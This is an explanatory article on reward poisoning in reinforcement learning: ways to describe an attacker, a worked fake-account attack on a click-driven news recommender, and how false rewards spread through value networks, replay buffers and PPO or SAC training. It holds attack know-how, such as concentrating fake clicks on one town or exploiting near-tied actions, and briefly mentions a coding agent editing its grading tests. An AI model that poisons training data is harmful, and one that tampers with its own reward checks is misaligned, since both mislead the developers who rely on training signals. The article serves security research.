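# Reward poisoning in reinforcement learning with neural value networks

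## What reward poisoning is and how to describe an attacker

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards for what it does. Developers use it to train game players, robot controllers, recommendation systems and language models. Reward poisoning means deliberately altering these rewards during training to change what the program learns. The attacker does not need to alter the program's code or directly edit the weights of its neural network. Training adjusts the network towards whatever behaviour earns high rewards, so false rewards can be enough to produce bad behaviour.

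The reward channel is the path by which rewards reach the learner, such as a simulator, a sensor, a user's clicks, a stored dataset, a model that grades answers, or an automatic checker. A training run's exposure to attack depends on who can write to this channel and how much they can change, so protecting a run begins with a written description of the attacker. Writing this description requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning.

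### States, rewards and values

At each step, the learner, or agent, observes a state s and picks an action a, and the environment returns a reward r, which is a single number, and a next state s′. In an Atari game, the state is the recent screen images, the action is a joystick move, and the reward is the change in score. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to pick actions. Most of the theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. An episode is a stretch of play from a starting state to an end.

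Rewards can come long after the actions that earned them. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the possible delay in their games at many thousands of steps. The agent therefore tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. With γ = 0, the agent would consider only the next reward. False rewards are discounted in the same way, so with γ = 0.99, a false reward of 10 that is 15 steps away adds 8.6 to the return.

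V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage of the action, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that state. The action gap is the difference in true value between the best action in a state and a rival action. Where the gap is small, a small distortion of the rewards can reverse the ranking of the two actions.

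The agent has to estimate these values from experience. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it can form a fresh estimate of V(s) from the reward it has just received and its existing prediction for the next state:

target = r + γV(s′)

The temporal-difference error is this target minus V(s), and the learner moves its prediction a fraction η of the way towards the target:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

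Q-learning does the same for actions. It assumes that the agent will choose the best next action, so its target is r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′). If an attacker replaces r with r + Δ, the target shifts by exactly Δ, and the learner cannot separate Δ from r using that step alone.

An agent can store its values in a table when the problem is small, but in a large problem a neural network, called the value network or critic, predicts them. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between its prediction and a target. Mnih and colleagues point out that these targets depend on the network's own weights, whereas the labels in supervised learning (learning from examples with the answers attached) are fixed from the start. A wrong reward corrupts a target, which changes the network, and the changed network then supplies the V(s′) in later targets, while a wrong label in supervised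 learning corrupts only one example.

Three algorithms recur in the literature on attacks. In Mnih and colleagues' DQN (deep Q-network), the network predicts Q for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random moves. PPO (proximal policy optimization), described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), trains a policy directly and uses a learned V(s) to estimate the advantages that determine which actions become more likely. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes SAC (soft actor-critic), in which a Q-network scores actions and a separate policy network is trained to choose high-scoring ones, with a bonus that keeps its choices partly random.

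That bonus makes SAC sensitive to the scale of the rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by the same positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged. Haarnoja and colleagues explain that in SAC it changes the best policy, unless the weight on the bonus changes to match. So someone who rescales the rewards without changing their order can alter the behaviour of an SAC agent whose bonus weight is fixed. The 2018 version adjusts the weight automatically.

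### Where the training data come from

PPO is an on-policy method, so it learns only from experience that its recent policy produced. Parallel copies of the agent play for a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm makes several passes over the data they collected before collecting new data. DQN and SAC are off-policy, so they can also learn from actions chosen by another policy, such as an earlier version of the agent. They store past steps in a replay buffer and sample from it at random. On-policy training is usually more stable, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), and off-policy training makes better use of each piece of data.

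Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset of recorded experience, with no new interaction. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that any off-policy algorithm can in principle do this if the dataset is loaded into the buffer and nothing is added afterward. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) says that the term "off-policy" often causes confusion in work on recommenders. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that "batch" can also describe a procedure that gathers new data between rounds. When assessing a run, it is therefore safer to ask whether new data will be collected than to rely on either term.

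How long a false reward stays in use depends on the training arrangement. PPO uses it for one round of passes and then discards it, though its effect on the weights remains. The DQN runs of Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames of a ten-million-frame run and drew 32 stored steps for every new one, so each step was drawn about 32 times on average before newer experience overwrote it. Offline learning uses the false reward in every pass over the data, and every later agent trained on the same file uses it again.

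### What counts as reward poisoning

*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) gives the standard formal description. At step t, the environment produces a true reward rₜ. The attacker adds a perturbation Δₜ, which may be zero, to the reward but does not alter the states or the action. The agent then receives the state sₜ, its action aₜ, the reward rₜ + Δₜ and the next state sₜ₊₁.

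An attacker can target an agent's rewards, environment, observations, actions or policy (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The attacks that researchers studied first mostly change what a trained agent sees. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes these as test-time attacks on a fixed policy, in which the attacker changes some pixels in a video-game frame and the agent picks a bad action. The agent behaves well again once the altered frames stop, because its policy hasn't changed. Reward poisoning changes the weights the agent learns, so the agent can misbehave even on genuine inputs.

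A badly designed reward is a different failure from poisoning, because nobody has altered anything. A news site that rewards its recommender for clicks may end up with a page full of lurid headlines. The recommender received the rewards the designers specified, but those rewards were a poor measure of what they wanted. Poisoning can look much the same, since in both cases the agent scores well in training and behaves badly. To distinguish the two, the designers can recompute the rewards from the raw logs using their intended rule. If the results differ from what the learner received, something altered the rewards on the way. If they match, the design is more likely to be the problem, although this check misses an attacker who falsified the clicks before they were logged.

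Sometimes the agent corrupts its own reward, as when a coding agent edits the tests that grade its work. The reward is false, as in poisoning, but there is no outside attacker. Ordinary training then reinforces the agent's tampering because it increases the reward. Some protections against poisoning also help here, especially limits on who and what can write to the reward channel.

Accidents can also corrupt rewards. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, Huang and Zhu (2019) distinguish their subject from earlier work on sensor errors, software bugs and randomly perturbed rewards because those disturbances are unintentional. An attacker, unlike a faulty sensor, can choose to corrupt the steps that matter. Xu and colleagues compared attacks with the same budget and found that adding a fixed amount to the reward at random steps was usually the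 least effective, and often left the agent performing about as well as with no attack. A training method that tolerates noisy rewards may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker.

### How the idea arose

The mathematics of reward poisoning began in work on helpful incentives. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) considers a teacher with gold stars, or a firm with discounts, who wants to influence someone else's behaviour and can only add incentives. The teacher attaches an extra reward Δ(s) to each state s, and the agent then acts optimally for the sum of its own reward and the extra one. No extra reward may exceed a cap, the expected total may not exceed a spending limit, and punishments are not allowed. These constraints resemble the budgets in later work on attacks. Inducing one particular policy is a linear program, which computers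 solve easily. Finding the best policy that a limited budget can induce is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. The paper also covers a teacher who does not know what the agent wants. The teacher guesses, offers incentives, watches the response, and rules out the guesses that do not fit. If the teacher had hostile aims, this would be close to a poisoning problem, except that the agent here already plans perfectly and has nothing to learn about its environment.

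*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies attacks on a learner in a bandit problem, the simplest form of reinforcement learning. The learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and its choice does not affect what situation comes next. The attack makes the learner choose a target arm in all but a small share of T rounds, and that share shrinks toward zero as T grows. The total change to the rewards grows only with the logarithm of T. The attacker lowers the rewards of the other arms, so the learner soon tries them only rarely and the attacker seldom has to act. Raising the target arm's rewards would also work, but the attacker would have to change them in nearly every round.

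Huang and Zhu studied problems with changing states, using costs that the agent minimises in place of rewards. They proved that Q-learning still converges when an attacker falsifies the costs, provided that the false costs are bounded and always the same for the same state and action. It converges to the values that correspond to the false costs, so convergence is not evidence that the rewards are clean. They also proved that the attacker cannot produce its chosen policy if the false costs stay within a certain region around the true costs.

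In the same year, other researchers poisoned stored datasets. Zhang and colleagues then studied attackers who watch the learner as it changes, and Xu and colleagues studied attacks on deep networks whose workings the attacker cannot see. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked when an attack can succeed with little tampering. They found that some environments resist such attacks even if the learner takes no special precautions.

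### Writing down the attacker

Huang and Zhu specify an attacker by its objective, information and available actions. For a real training run, it helps to divide the available actions further, starting with where the attacker tampers with the reward channel.

Where an attacker gets in determines much of what they can see and change. Jun and colleagues describe large click-driven systems in which different machines choose an item, record the response and update the policy. An attacker can get in where the system joins the click to the record of the item shown, or where the joined data pass to the learning module. In either position, the attacker sees every choice and can alter every reward, whereas a user who clicks dishonestly sees only their own screen. Raters who score a model's outputs are in a similar position to that user, and are the motivating case for Xu and colleagues. Access can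 also be physical. Huang and Zhu give the example of a drone that earns reward for getting close to a destination and measures the distance by GPS, so forged GPS signals produce false rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues point to simulators from untrusted suppliers, which can be tampered with before the developer installs them.

Zhang and colleagues cite the chatbot Tay as a real case of hostile feedback. Twitter users taught it to make racist and misogynistic remarks soon after its release in 2016. The episode shows how quickly hostile users can appear, but it is weaker evidence of reward poisoning because Zhang and colleagues do not trace the damage to a numerical reward.

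Huang and Zhu distinguish four levels of attacker knowledge. An omniscient attacker knows how the environment moves from state to state and the true cost of every action in every state, as well as the history so far. A peer attacker knows what the agent has seen, which is the past states, actions and costs. An ignorant attacker knows only the past costs, and a blind one knows nothing. These levels don't cover what the attacker knows about the learner, which should be described separately. Zhang and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who knows everything except future randomness, including the environment, the algorithm and the learner's current table of Q values. Xu and colleagues assume a black-box attacker, who sees each state, action and reward as it occurs but does not know the algorithm, the network or the dynamics of the environment, and lacks the memory and computing power to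 learn them from past data.

An attacker may know the environment but not the agent being trained, or the reverse. Anyone can study a public simulator without knowing what network a company trains on it, and an insider may have the network's weights but know little about the users. Keeping the algorithm secret is a weak defence, since Xu and colleagues damaged agents in most of their tests without knowing the algorithm.

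Attackers also differ in when they can choose their changes. Some must decide on each change as the reward is delivered, while others can wait until an episode or a whole batch is complete. Waiting helps because the attacker can see how things turned out before choosing what to alter, but it is not always possible. Xu and colleagues object that the attacker in an earlier attack on deep agents, from 2020, receives a full training batch before choosing the changes, which is too late if the agent updates after every step. Someone who can edit an offline dataset has the easiest position, as Zhang and colleagues remark, because all the data are available at once.

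An attack is adaptive if its changes depend on what the agent has learned so far, and non-adaptive if the same state, action and next state always produce the same change. Huang and Zhu call an attack "stealthy" if the false cost is always the same for the same state and action, because they reason that consistent falsehoods are hard to detect. Even a very large change can be stealthy in this sense.

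The attack budget sets limits on the alteration. Xu and colleagues use three, and the letters recur in later discussions:

- B is the largest change at any one step, the maximum of |Δₜ|.
- C is the number of steps at which the attacker changes the reward at all.
- E is the total change within one episode, the sum of |Δₜ| over its steps.

The total change over a run cannot exceed B times C. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues scaled these limits to the task. They set B above the range of possible episode totals divided by the length of the longest episode, kept E below the undivided range, and varied C from 0.5% to 20% of all steps. For example, if an episode lasts at most 200 steps and can earn between 0 and 100, B would be above 0.5 and E below 100. In a run of a million steps, C would be between 5,000 and 200,000. These limits are experimental choices and do not show what level of alteration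 is safe.

Papers define "cost" differently, which can mislead readers who compare them. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also write C, but use it for the summed size of all changes, which is also what Jun and colleagues call attack cost. Zhang and colleagues cap the change per step and use "attack cost" for the number of rounds in which the learner does not yet follow the target policy. An attack can score low on that last measure and still change many rewards by a large amount.

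The value of B also depends on where along the channel it is measured. Mnih and colleagues turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward into −1 before training on it. This conversion keeps a very large false reward from having more effect than a small one, but it also magnifies small changes. An attacker who changes the reward before the conversion needs to add only 0.001 to a reward of zero for the learner to receive 1. For a system like this, the description should give one value of B for the point where the attacker acts and another for the point where the learner receives the reward.

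The situation may also limit what an attacker can do. Huang and Zhu give two examples, an attacker who can falsify rewards only in certain states and one who can only flip their sign. An attacker who can only add to rewards is like the teacher with the gold stars.

The last part of describing an attacker is the goal. An attacker may simply want the agent to perform badly. Xu and colleagues measure this by the true value of the best policy that the agent learns under attack. This value has to be measured with clean rewards, because an agent that has learned the wrong task can earn excellent poisoned rewards. Another attacker may want the agent to learn a specific behaviour, called a target policy. Zhang and colleagues let that policy be partial, so it specifies acceptable actions only in the states the attacker cares about, often a small number, and leaves the others free. A third possible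 goal is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

The attacker's goal determines which tests could detect the attack. Average performance on clean rewards will reveal an agent that does poorly overall. But this average may barely change if the attacker targets a few rare states, and it may not change at all if the attacker plants a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the test.

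### An example: a recommender that learns from clicks

A hypothetical news site recommends articles to its readers. The state is a reader's profile and the articles shown so far in this visit, the action is the next article to show, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Each visit is an episode. The site makes a million recommendations a day. A publisher wants the site to push its articles to readers in one town, and it runs 500 fake accounts, each of which visits once a day and sees 20 recommendations. Jun and colleagues imagine an attacker with a similar aim, who wants to steer articles to readers in a particular political base.

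| Item | Entry for this attacker |
|---|---|
| Point of access | Clicks from 500 accounts; no access to other readers' clicks, to the logs or to the learner |
| Knowledge of the environment | What the site shows its own accounts; little about how other readers respond |
| Knowledge of the learner | No direct view; changing recommendations give hints about the current policy |
| Timing | Step by step, with no later corrections; adaptive only as far as the hints allow |
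| Largest change B | 1 |
| Altered steps C | At most 10,000 a day, or 1% of recommendations |
| Change per episode E | At most 20 |
| Goal | Partial target policy: show the publisher's articles to readers in the town, anything elsewhere |

A fake account has no honest click to falsify, so "change" must mean the difference from what a genuine reader with the same profile would have done. Many of the 10,000 responses will involve no change, because the genuine reader would not have clicked either. B is 1 only because the reward is a click. Zhang and colleagues mention purchases and time spent on a page as other common rewards for recommenders. If this site rewarded reading time in seconds, a fake account could leave an article open for an hour, and B would have no limit unless the site set one.

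This publisher is much weaker than the attacker in Jun and colleagues' bandit work, who can lower the reward for any rival choice before the learner sees it. The publisher cannot stop a real reader from clicking on a rival's article, so that attack's logarithmic bound on the total change to rewards does not carry over.

Fake accounts that supply 1% of views can be enough to lift the publisher's article above a more popular rival. Suppose for now that the site ranks articles by average click rate, and that the fake accounts supply a share q of every article's views. They always click on the publisher's article and never on the rival's. If the rival's true lead in click rate is g, the site observes a lead of (1 − q)g − q, so the publisher's article ranks higher whenever g is less than q/(1 − q). With q at 1%, the fake accounts can overcome a lead of up to about one percentage point. If click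 rates on the site are 3% or 4%, many rival articles have a lead smaller than that.

Suppose all 500 accounts now pose as residents of the town. If the town accounts for 50,000 of the million daily views, fake ones included, then q among its readers is 20%, and the publisher can overcome a lead of 25 percentage points without spending more than before. The table's figure of 1% is correct but badly understates the danger, so such a description should give C separately for any group of states that an attacker could single out. A neural recommender does not keep a separate average for each town, however, so the false clicks may also change what readers elsewhere see, to an extent depending on how its value network generalises from one profile to another.

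## Tracing a false reward through the value network to the policy

The rule that updates the network's weights influences how much the news site's false clicks affect readers outside the town. It also determines how a false reward reaches earlier states and passes from the critic into the policy.

### One false reward, one update

A table stores each value separately, so a false reward changes one entry. A critic computes every value from a shared set of weights, θ. The gradient ∇V(s) lists how much V(s) would change for a small increase in each weight. Training treats the target as a fixed label and moves each weight in proportion to its entry in this list. If δ is the temporal-difference error and η the step size, the update is

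θ ← θ + ηδ∇V(s)

An attacker who adds Δ to the reward changes the error to δ + Δ, so the weights move by an extra ηΔ∇V(s). To find the effect on some other state x, multiply the extra movement of each weight by that weight's influence on V(x), and add up the products:

extra change in V(x) ≈ ηΔ ∇V(x)·∇V(s)

The dot product ∇V(x)·∇V(s), known as the neural tangent kernel, is large when the two values depend on the same weights in the same way, so it measures how similarly the network represents the two states during learning. If it is zero, the false reward at s leaves V(x) unchanged, and if it is negative, V(x) moves in the opposite direction to V(s). *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) derives the same relation for Q-values.

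The formula is an approximation because the gradient changes as the weights move. It works well for small steps but badly for the large steps that a huge Δ produces. The usual averaging over a batch of m examples divides the effect of one false reward by m. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, also change the size of the effect.

The formula is exact for a linear critic, which computes V(s) as a weighted sum of the state's features φ(s), so ∇V(s) = φ(s). Suppose state A has features (1, 0) and state B has features (0.8, 0.6). With η = 0.1, an attacker subtracts 10 from one reward at A, so Δ = −10. Then V(A) changes by 0.1 × (−10) × 1 = −1.0, and V(B) changes by 0.1 × (−10) × 0.8 = −0.8. B loses 80% as much value as A, although the agent has not visited B and the attacker has not changed its rewards.

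Clean data from B will move B's value back toward its true value, but this can shift the error to other states. The table adds a third state, C, with features (0.6, 0.8). All true values are zero, and for now each target is just the reward. The last column shows the values the critic converges to if the attacker subtracts 10 from every reward at A and the critic also trains on clean rewards at B but has no data from C.

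| State | Features | Change after one false reward at A | Final change with lasting false rewards at A and clean data at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −1.0 | −10 |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | +4.7 |

To fit both A and B, the critic needs a weight of −10 on the first feature and about +13.3 on the second. The value of C depends more on the second feature, so a false punishment elsewhere raises it and makes C look attractive, even though the agent has not visited C.

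St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, derive a general formula for value learning in infinitely wide networks. The rewards enter it additively, so the part due to an attack separates out. Let X be the batch of training inputs, **Δ** the list of changes to their rewards, K the matrix of kernel values and t the training time on that batch. While the rest of the target stays fixed, the false rewards change the prediction at x by

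K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ [I − exp(−tK(X,X))] **Δ**

where I is the identity matrix. The exponential shrinks to zero as training continues, and the critic then fits the false rewards exactly. The inverse matrix accounts for the pull of the other examples in the batch, which is what raised C in the table. Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change during training, so the formula is a guide to them and not an exact prediction.

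### How widely real networks spread an update

The overlap of 0.8 between A and B is an invented number. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) measured how updates to a critic spread between neighbouring states in three Atari games. After an update on one stored step, the researchers checked how much the error fell at steps up to 30 before or after it in the same stretch of play. When the critic learned from fixed targets, such as recorded returns or a trained network's values, the update also reduced the error at steps up to about ten away. Under Q-learning, where the targets come from the network's own predictions, this reduction was less than a tenth as large and faded faster with distance.

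*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) also reports that value networks trained on temporal-difference errors made updates much like those of a lookup table, whereas in networks trained directly as policies, an update for one state had more effect on behaviour in others. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces the table-like behaviour to early training, when the value network has to fit targets that differ sharply between nearby states.

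These results suggest that the effect of a false reward in a DQN-style agent will often stay closer to the state where the reward occurred than the linear example implies. But they come from clean training, and an attacker can choose states that the network represents similarly. The spread also depends on the training targets. Bengio and colleagues found that nearby states had more similar gradients when the targets relied more on actual rewards and less on predictions. PPO critics usually train on such targets, so they may spread a false reward more widely.

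### How the error reaches earlier states

Bootstrapping, which uses one prediction as part of the target for another, spreads the error caused by a false reward from the state where it occurred to the states that lead there. Suppose state P leads to A, and a single false reward has lowered V(A) by 1.0. With γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, the next target for P is too low by 0.99, so V(P) falls by about 0.1. Each clean visit to A removes a tenth of the remaining error in V(A), so about a third is left after ten visits. The error from a one-off false reward therefore fades as it spreads, provided the agent keeps returning to A.

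A lasting change does not fade. If the attacker changes the reward by Δ every time the agent reaches a certain point, the correct value for the false rewards changes by γᵏΔ at a state k steps earlier. With γ = 0.99, the effect is still 90% of Δ at ten steps and 37% at a hundred. If the agent reaches the point only some of the time, the probability of reaching it multiplies these figures. A change of Δ at every step moves the value by

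Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ)

so a false 0.1 per step adds 10 to every value when γ is 0.99 and the task never ends.

Zhang and colleagues proved that in tabular Q-learning, if no single reward is changed by more than B, every learned Q-value eventually stays within B/(1 − γ) of its true value, even when the attacker adapts to the learner. The proof requires step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. A constant change of +B or −B reaches the limit. Huang and Zhu show that when the false costs are consistent and the optimal policy stays the same, the learned values shift in direct proportion to the falsification. *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a related result "No Butterfly Effect", because a small falsification cannot greatly change the values that Q-learning settles on.

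Neural critics lack this guarantee, because generalisation and bootstrapping can amplify each other. Suppose that A now leads to B, that B's true value is zero, and that a fixed dataset contains steps from A but none from B. The attacker has subtracted 10 from every reward at A. A tabular critic would settle at V(A) = −10. The linear critic lowers V(B) whenever it lowers V(A), which lowers A's target further because the target includes V(B). V(A) settles at about −48, the solution of V(A) = −10 + 0.99 × 0.8 × V(A). If B's first feature were 1.1 instead of 0.8, V(A) would fall without limit.

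Achiam and colleagues describe this kind of loop as a cause of divergence. They prove that linear Q-learning is stable when other state-action pairs have little enough influence on each pair's predicted value, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. At γ = 0.99, the condition limits the combined influence of the other pairs to about 1/200 of the pair's own. They call this condition extremely restrictive, and learning often succeeds without it, so a critic that violates it will not necessarily diverge. The loop is most dangerous where clean data are missing. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that raising the value of one action often raises the values of all actions in the next state, so training on ordinary game screens can start the same feedback.

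### What replay and target networks change

A replay buffer turns one false reward into many updates. In the DQN runs described earlier, the learner drew each stored step about 32 times on average. Suppose a step records the agent's only visit to a state, and each draw moves the value a tenth of the way to its target. After 32 draws, the value has absorbed about 97% of the false reward, compared with 10% after a single update. If the buffer also holds 99 clean records of the same state and action, the value settles near the average of all 100, which is off by only 1% of Δ. Rare states are therefore the most exposed, unless the network represents them like common states, whose clean data then limits the error.

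Some systems draw records with large temporal-difference errors more often. A surprising false reward then gets extra draws until the critic has fitted it.

A target network is an older copy of the critic that supplies the predicted part of the target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the DQN target as

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′; θ⁻)

where θ⁻ stands for the copied weights, and the second term drops out when the episode ends. The copy delays only that second term. The reward r, true or false, goes straight into the current critic.

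The error can therefore immediately affect the state where it occurred and states the network represents similarly. It spreads to earlier states through bootstrapping only after the copy is updated. With one-step targets and no generalisation between states, a false reward needs k refreshes of the copy to affect a state k steps earlier. If the system refreshes the copy every 10,000 updates, the reward takes about 200,000 updates to affect a state 20 steps earlier. Targets that add up several actual rewards before using a prediction shorten this delay. SAC usually moves its copy a small fraction of the way towards the current network at each update, so the effect spreads back gradually instead.

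Achiam and colleagues speculate that such delays give bad updates time to average out before they spread. Averaging would help against isolated false rewards, but not against a lasting change. In the example with no data from B, full training between refreshes takes V(A) to −10, then −17.9, then −24.2, and eventually to the same −48.

Refreshing the target network less often is not necessarily safer. In the experiments of *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026), very frequent refreshes sometimes made learning fail. With medium intervals, learning was fast but stopped improving, and with long intervals it was slow but succeeded. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an outdated copy can steer updates the wrong way once the values change direction. If engineers correct the rewards after an attack but keep the old target network, it continues to supply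 poisoned values until its next refresh, and the correction then moves backwards as slowly as the error did.

### From the critic to the policy

In DQN, a false reward changes the agent's choice as soon as it changes which action has the highest Q.

SAC responds more gradually. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) gives SAC's training rules for a radio controller. If the policy can take any form, the best one chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/w), where w is the weight on the randomness bonus. At the paper's setting of w = 0.2, a false change of 0.2 in the difference between two Q-values multiplies the odds between the actions by 2.7, and a change of 1 multiplies them by about 150. SAC trains two Q-networks and uses the lower of their predictions to counter overestimation, but this offers little protection against a false reward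 because both networks learn from the same altered target.

PPO uses the critic to estimate advantages, most often by the method in Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. The estimate at step t adds up the temporal-difference errors from that step onwards:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on actual rewards. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the first error, and at λ = 1, it equals the actual discounted return minus V(sₜ).

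Adding Δ to one reward adds Δ to the TD error at that step and (γλ)ˡΔ to the advantage l steps earlier. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weight is 0.94 one step back, 0.54 at ten steps and 0.05 at fifty. Every action in that stretch gets some credit or blame for the false reward, even if it had no effect on that reward. Credit unrelated to an action tends to cancel out over many episodes, but credit from a single false reward can't, because it occurs only once. PPO implementations usually train the critic on Âₜ + V(sₜ), so the false reward also enters the value targets of earlier states with the same weights, without first having to spread through bootstrapping.

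#### One outlier in a normalised batch

Many PPO implementations subtract the batch average from the advantages and divide by their standard deviation. This keeps the size of policy updates steady, but it lets one false reward affect every example in the batch. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 clean advantages with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker adds 100 to one reward late in a long episode. With the weights above, this adds about 1,680 to the sum of the advantages, which raises the average to 1.7 and the standard deviation to about 9.

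An action elsewhere in the batch with a clean advantage of +1 now has a normalised advantage of about (1 − 1.7)/9, or −0.08, so training makes it slightly less likely even though it was clearly better than average. If the clean advantages follow a bell curve, about 95% of the actions outside the affected stretch end up with negative advantages. Their signals also shrink to about a ninth of their former size, while the action at the false reward gets an advantage of nearly +11.

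PPO limits the damage from that +11. Once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one passes a set limit, raising the probability further no longer improves the training objective. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) points out that this limit applies only to states in the current batch. Because the policy network generalises, its behaviour in other states can change by more than the limit.

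#### How the critic absorbs a consistent false reward

The critic learns to predict a false reward that recurs. Suppose the attacker adds Δ whenever the agent takes action a in state s, and the policy takes that action with probability p. The critic's value estimate for s then rises by pΔ. Leaving aside later effects, the advantage of a rises by (1 − p)Δ, and the advantage of every other action falls by pΔ.

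With Δ = 10 and p = 0.1, the favoured action's advantage rises by 9 and its rivals' advantages fall by 1. Training makes the action more common, and when p reaches 0.9, the rise is only 1 and the fall is 9. As p approaches 1, the temporal-difference errors on the path the agent usually takes return to normal. An agent that has fully learned the attacker's preferred action may therefore have small errors and a well-fitted critic.

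If the agent receives the false reward in state s whichever action it takes, V(s) rises by the full amount and the advantages of the actions in s don't change. The attack then affects the agent's earlier choices, by raising the estimated value of actions that lead to s.

A poisoned critic can go on misleading the policy after the rewards are clean again, to a degree that depends on λ. Suppose that one action leads to state B from the linear example, where V is too low by 0.8, and that the values of the other states are correct. At λ = 0, the advantage of that action is too low by 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79. At λ = 0.95, the prediction for the next state has a weight of only 0.05 × 0.99, so the error is about 0.04. At λ = 1, the error is zero because the estimate uses no prediction of future value. Schulman and colleagues show that in this case a wrong critic does not bias the policy update,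 though the estimates are noisier. A high λ reduces the effect of leftover errors in the critic, but it also carries new false rewards further back.

#### How the policy changes the later data

The policy determines which states and actions the learner sees next, so a distorted policy can preserve the error that caused it. When a false reward makes an action look too good, the agent tends to repeat it, and clean rewards then correct the value. But the agent tends to avoid an action that a false reward makes look too bad, so it may never collect the clean rewards that would correct the value. Xu and colleagues identify this lack of sampling as the weakness that their attacks exploit. Random exploration reduces it but lowers performance.

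Tang and Berseth describe a further cycle between the critic and the policy. Updating the critic on one batch also changes its values for inputs outside that batch. This alters the direction in which the policy moves, and the changed policy then alters the critic's next targets. These side effects accumulate and can amplify each other, even without poisoned rewards. In some offline methods, the critic learns without using the policy's choices, so changes to the policy do not affect the critic.

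### When values and behaviour come apart

An attack can distort every value without changing the agent's behaviour. For example, a constant bonus in a task that never ends distorts a table's values as much as the limit B allows, but it raises the value of every action equally, so the agent makes the same choices as before.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much larger family of harmless changes while studying extra rewards meant to speed up learning. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, or potential, to each state. For each move from s to s′, add

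γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Over three steps, the discounted additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), then γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂). Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next addition. If the task continues indefinitely and the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no later action can change it. V(s) and Q(s,a) both fall by Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage, stays the same. An attacker could lower one state's value by 1,000 in this way and gain nothing once the critic has adjusted.

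The changes can still matter during training. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding such rewards has the same effect on learning as starting with different Q-values. A badly chosen Φ could therefore worsen early exploration, and a short run might end before the agent recovers. In PPO with λ below 1, the added rewards also distort the advantage estimates if the critic has not adjusted to them. A neural network may also represent the shifted values less accurately than the original ones.

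Ng and colleagues also show that any addition outside this family can change the optimal policy in some environments, though not necessarily in a particular one. For example, an attacker who lowers the reward of an action that is already the worst in its state usually doesn't change the optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

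Near-ties between actions produce the opposite mismatch, where behaviour changes but the values barely do. Suppose an agent passes through a state once per episode, and its two actions there have true values of 10.00 and 9.99. An attacker who always subtracts 0.02 from the reward for the better action lowers its learned value to 9.98. The agent switches to the other action, and the state's learned value falls by only 0.1%, to 9.99. Such gaps between action values largely determine the thresholds that Zhang and colleagues, and later Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, derive for successful attacks.

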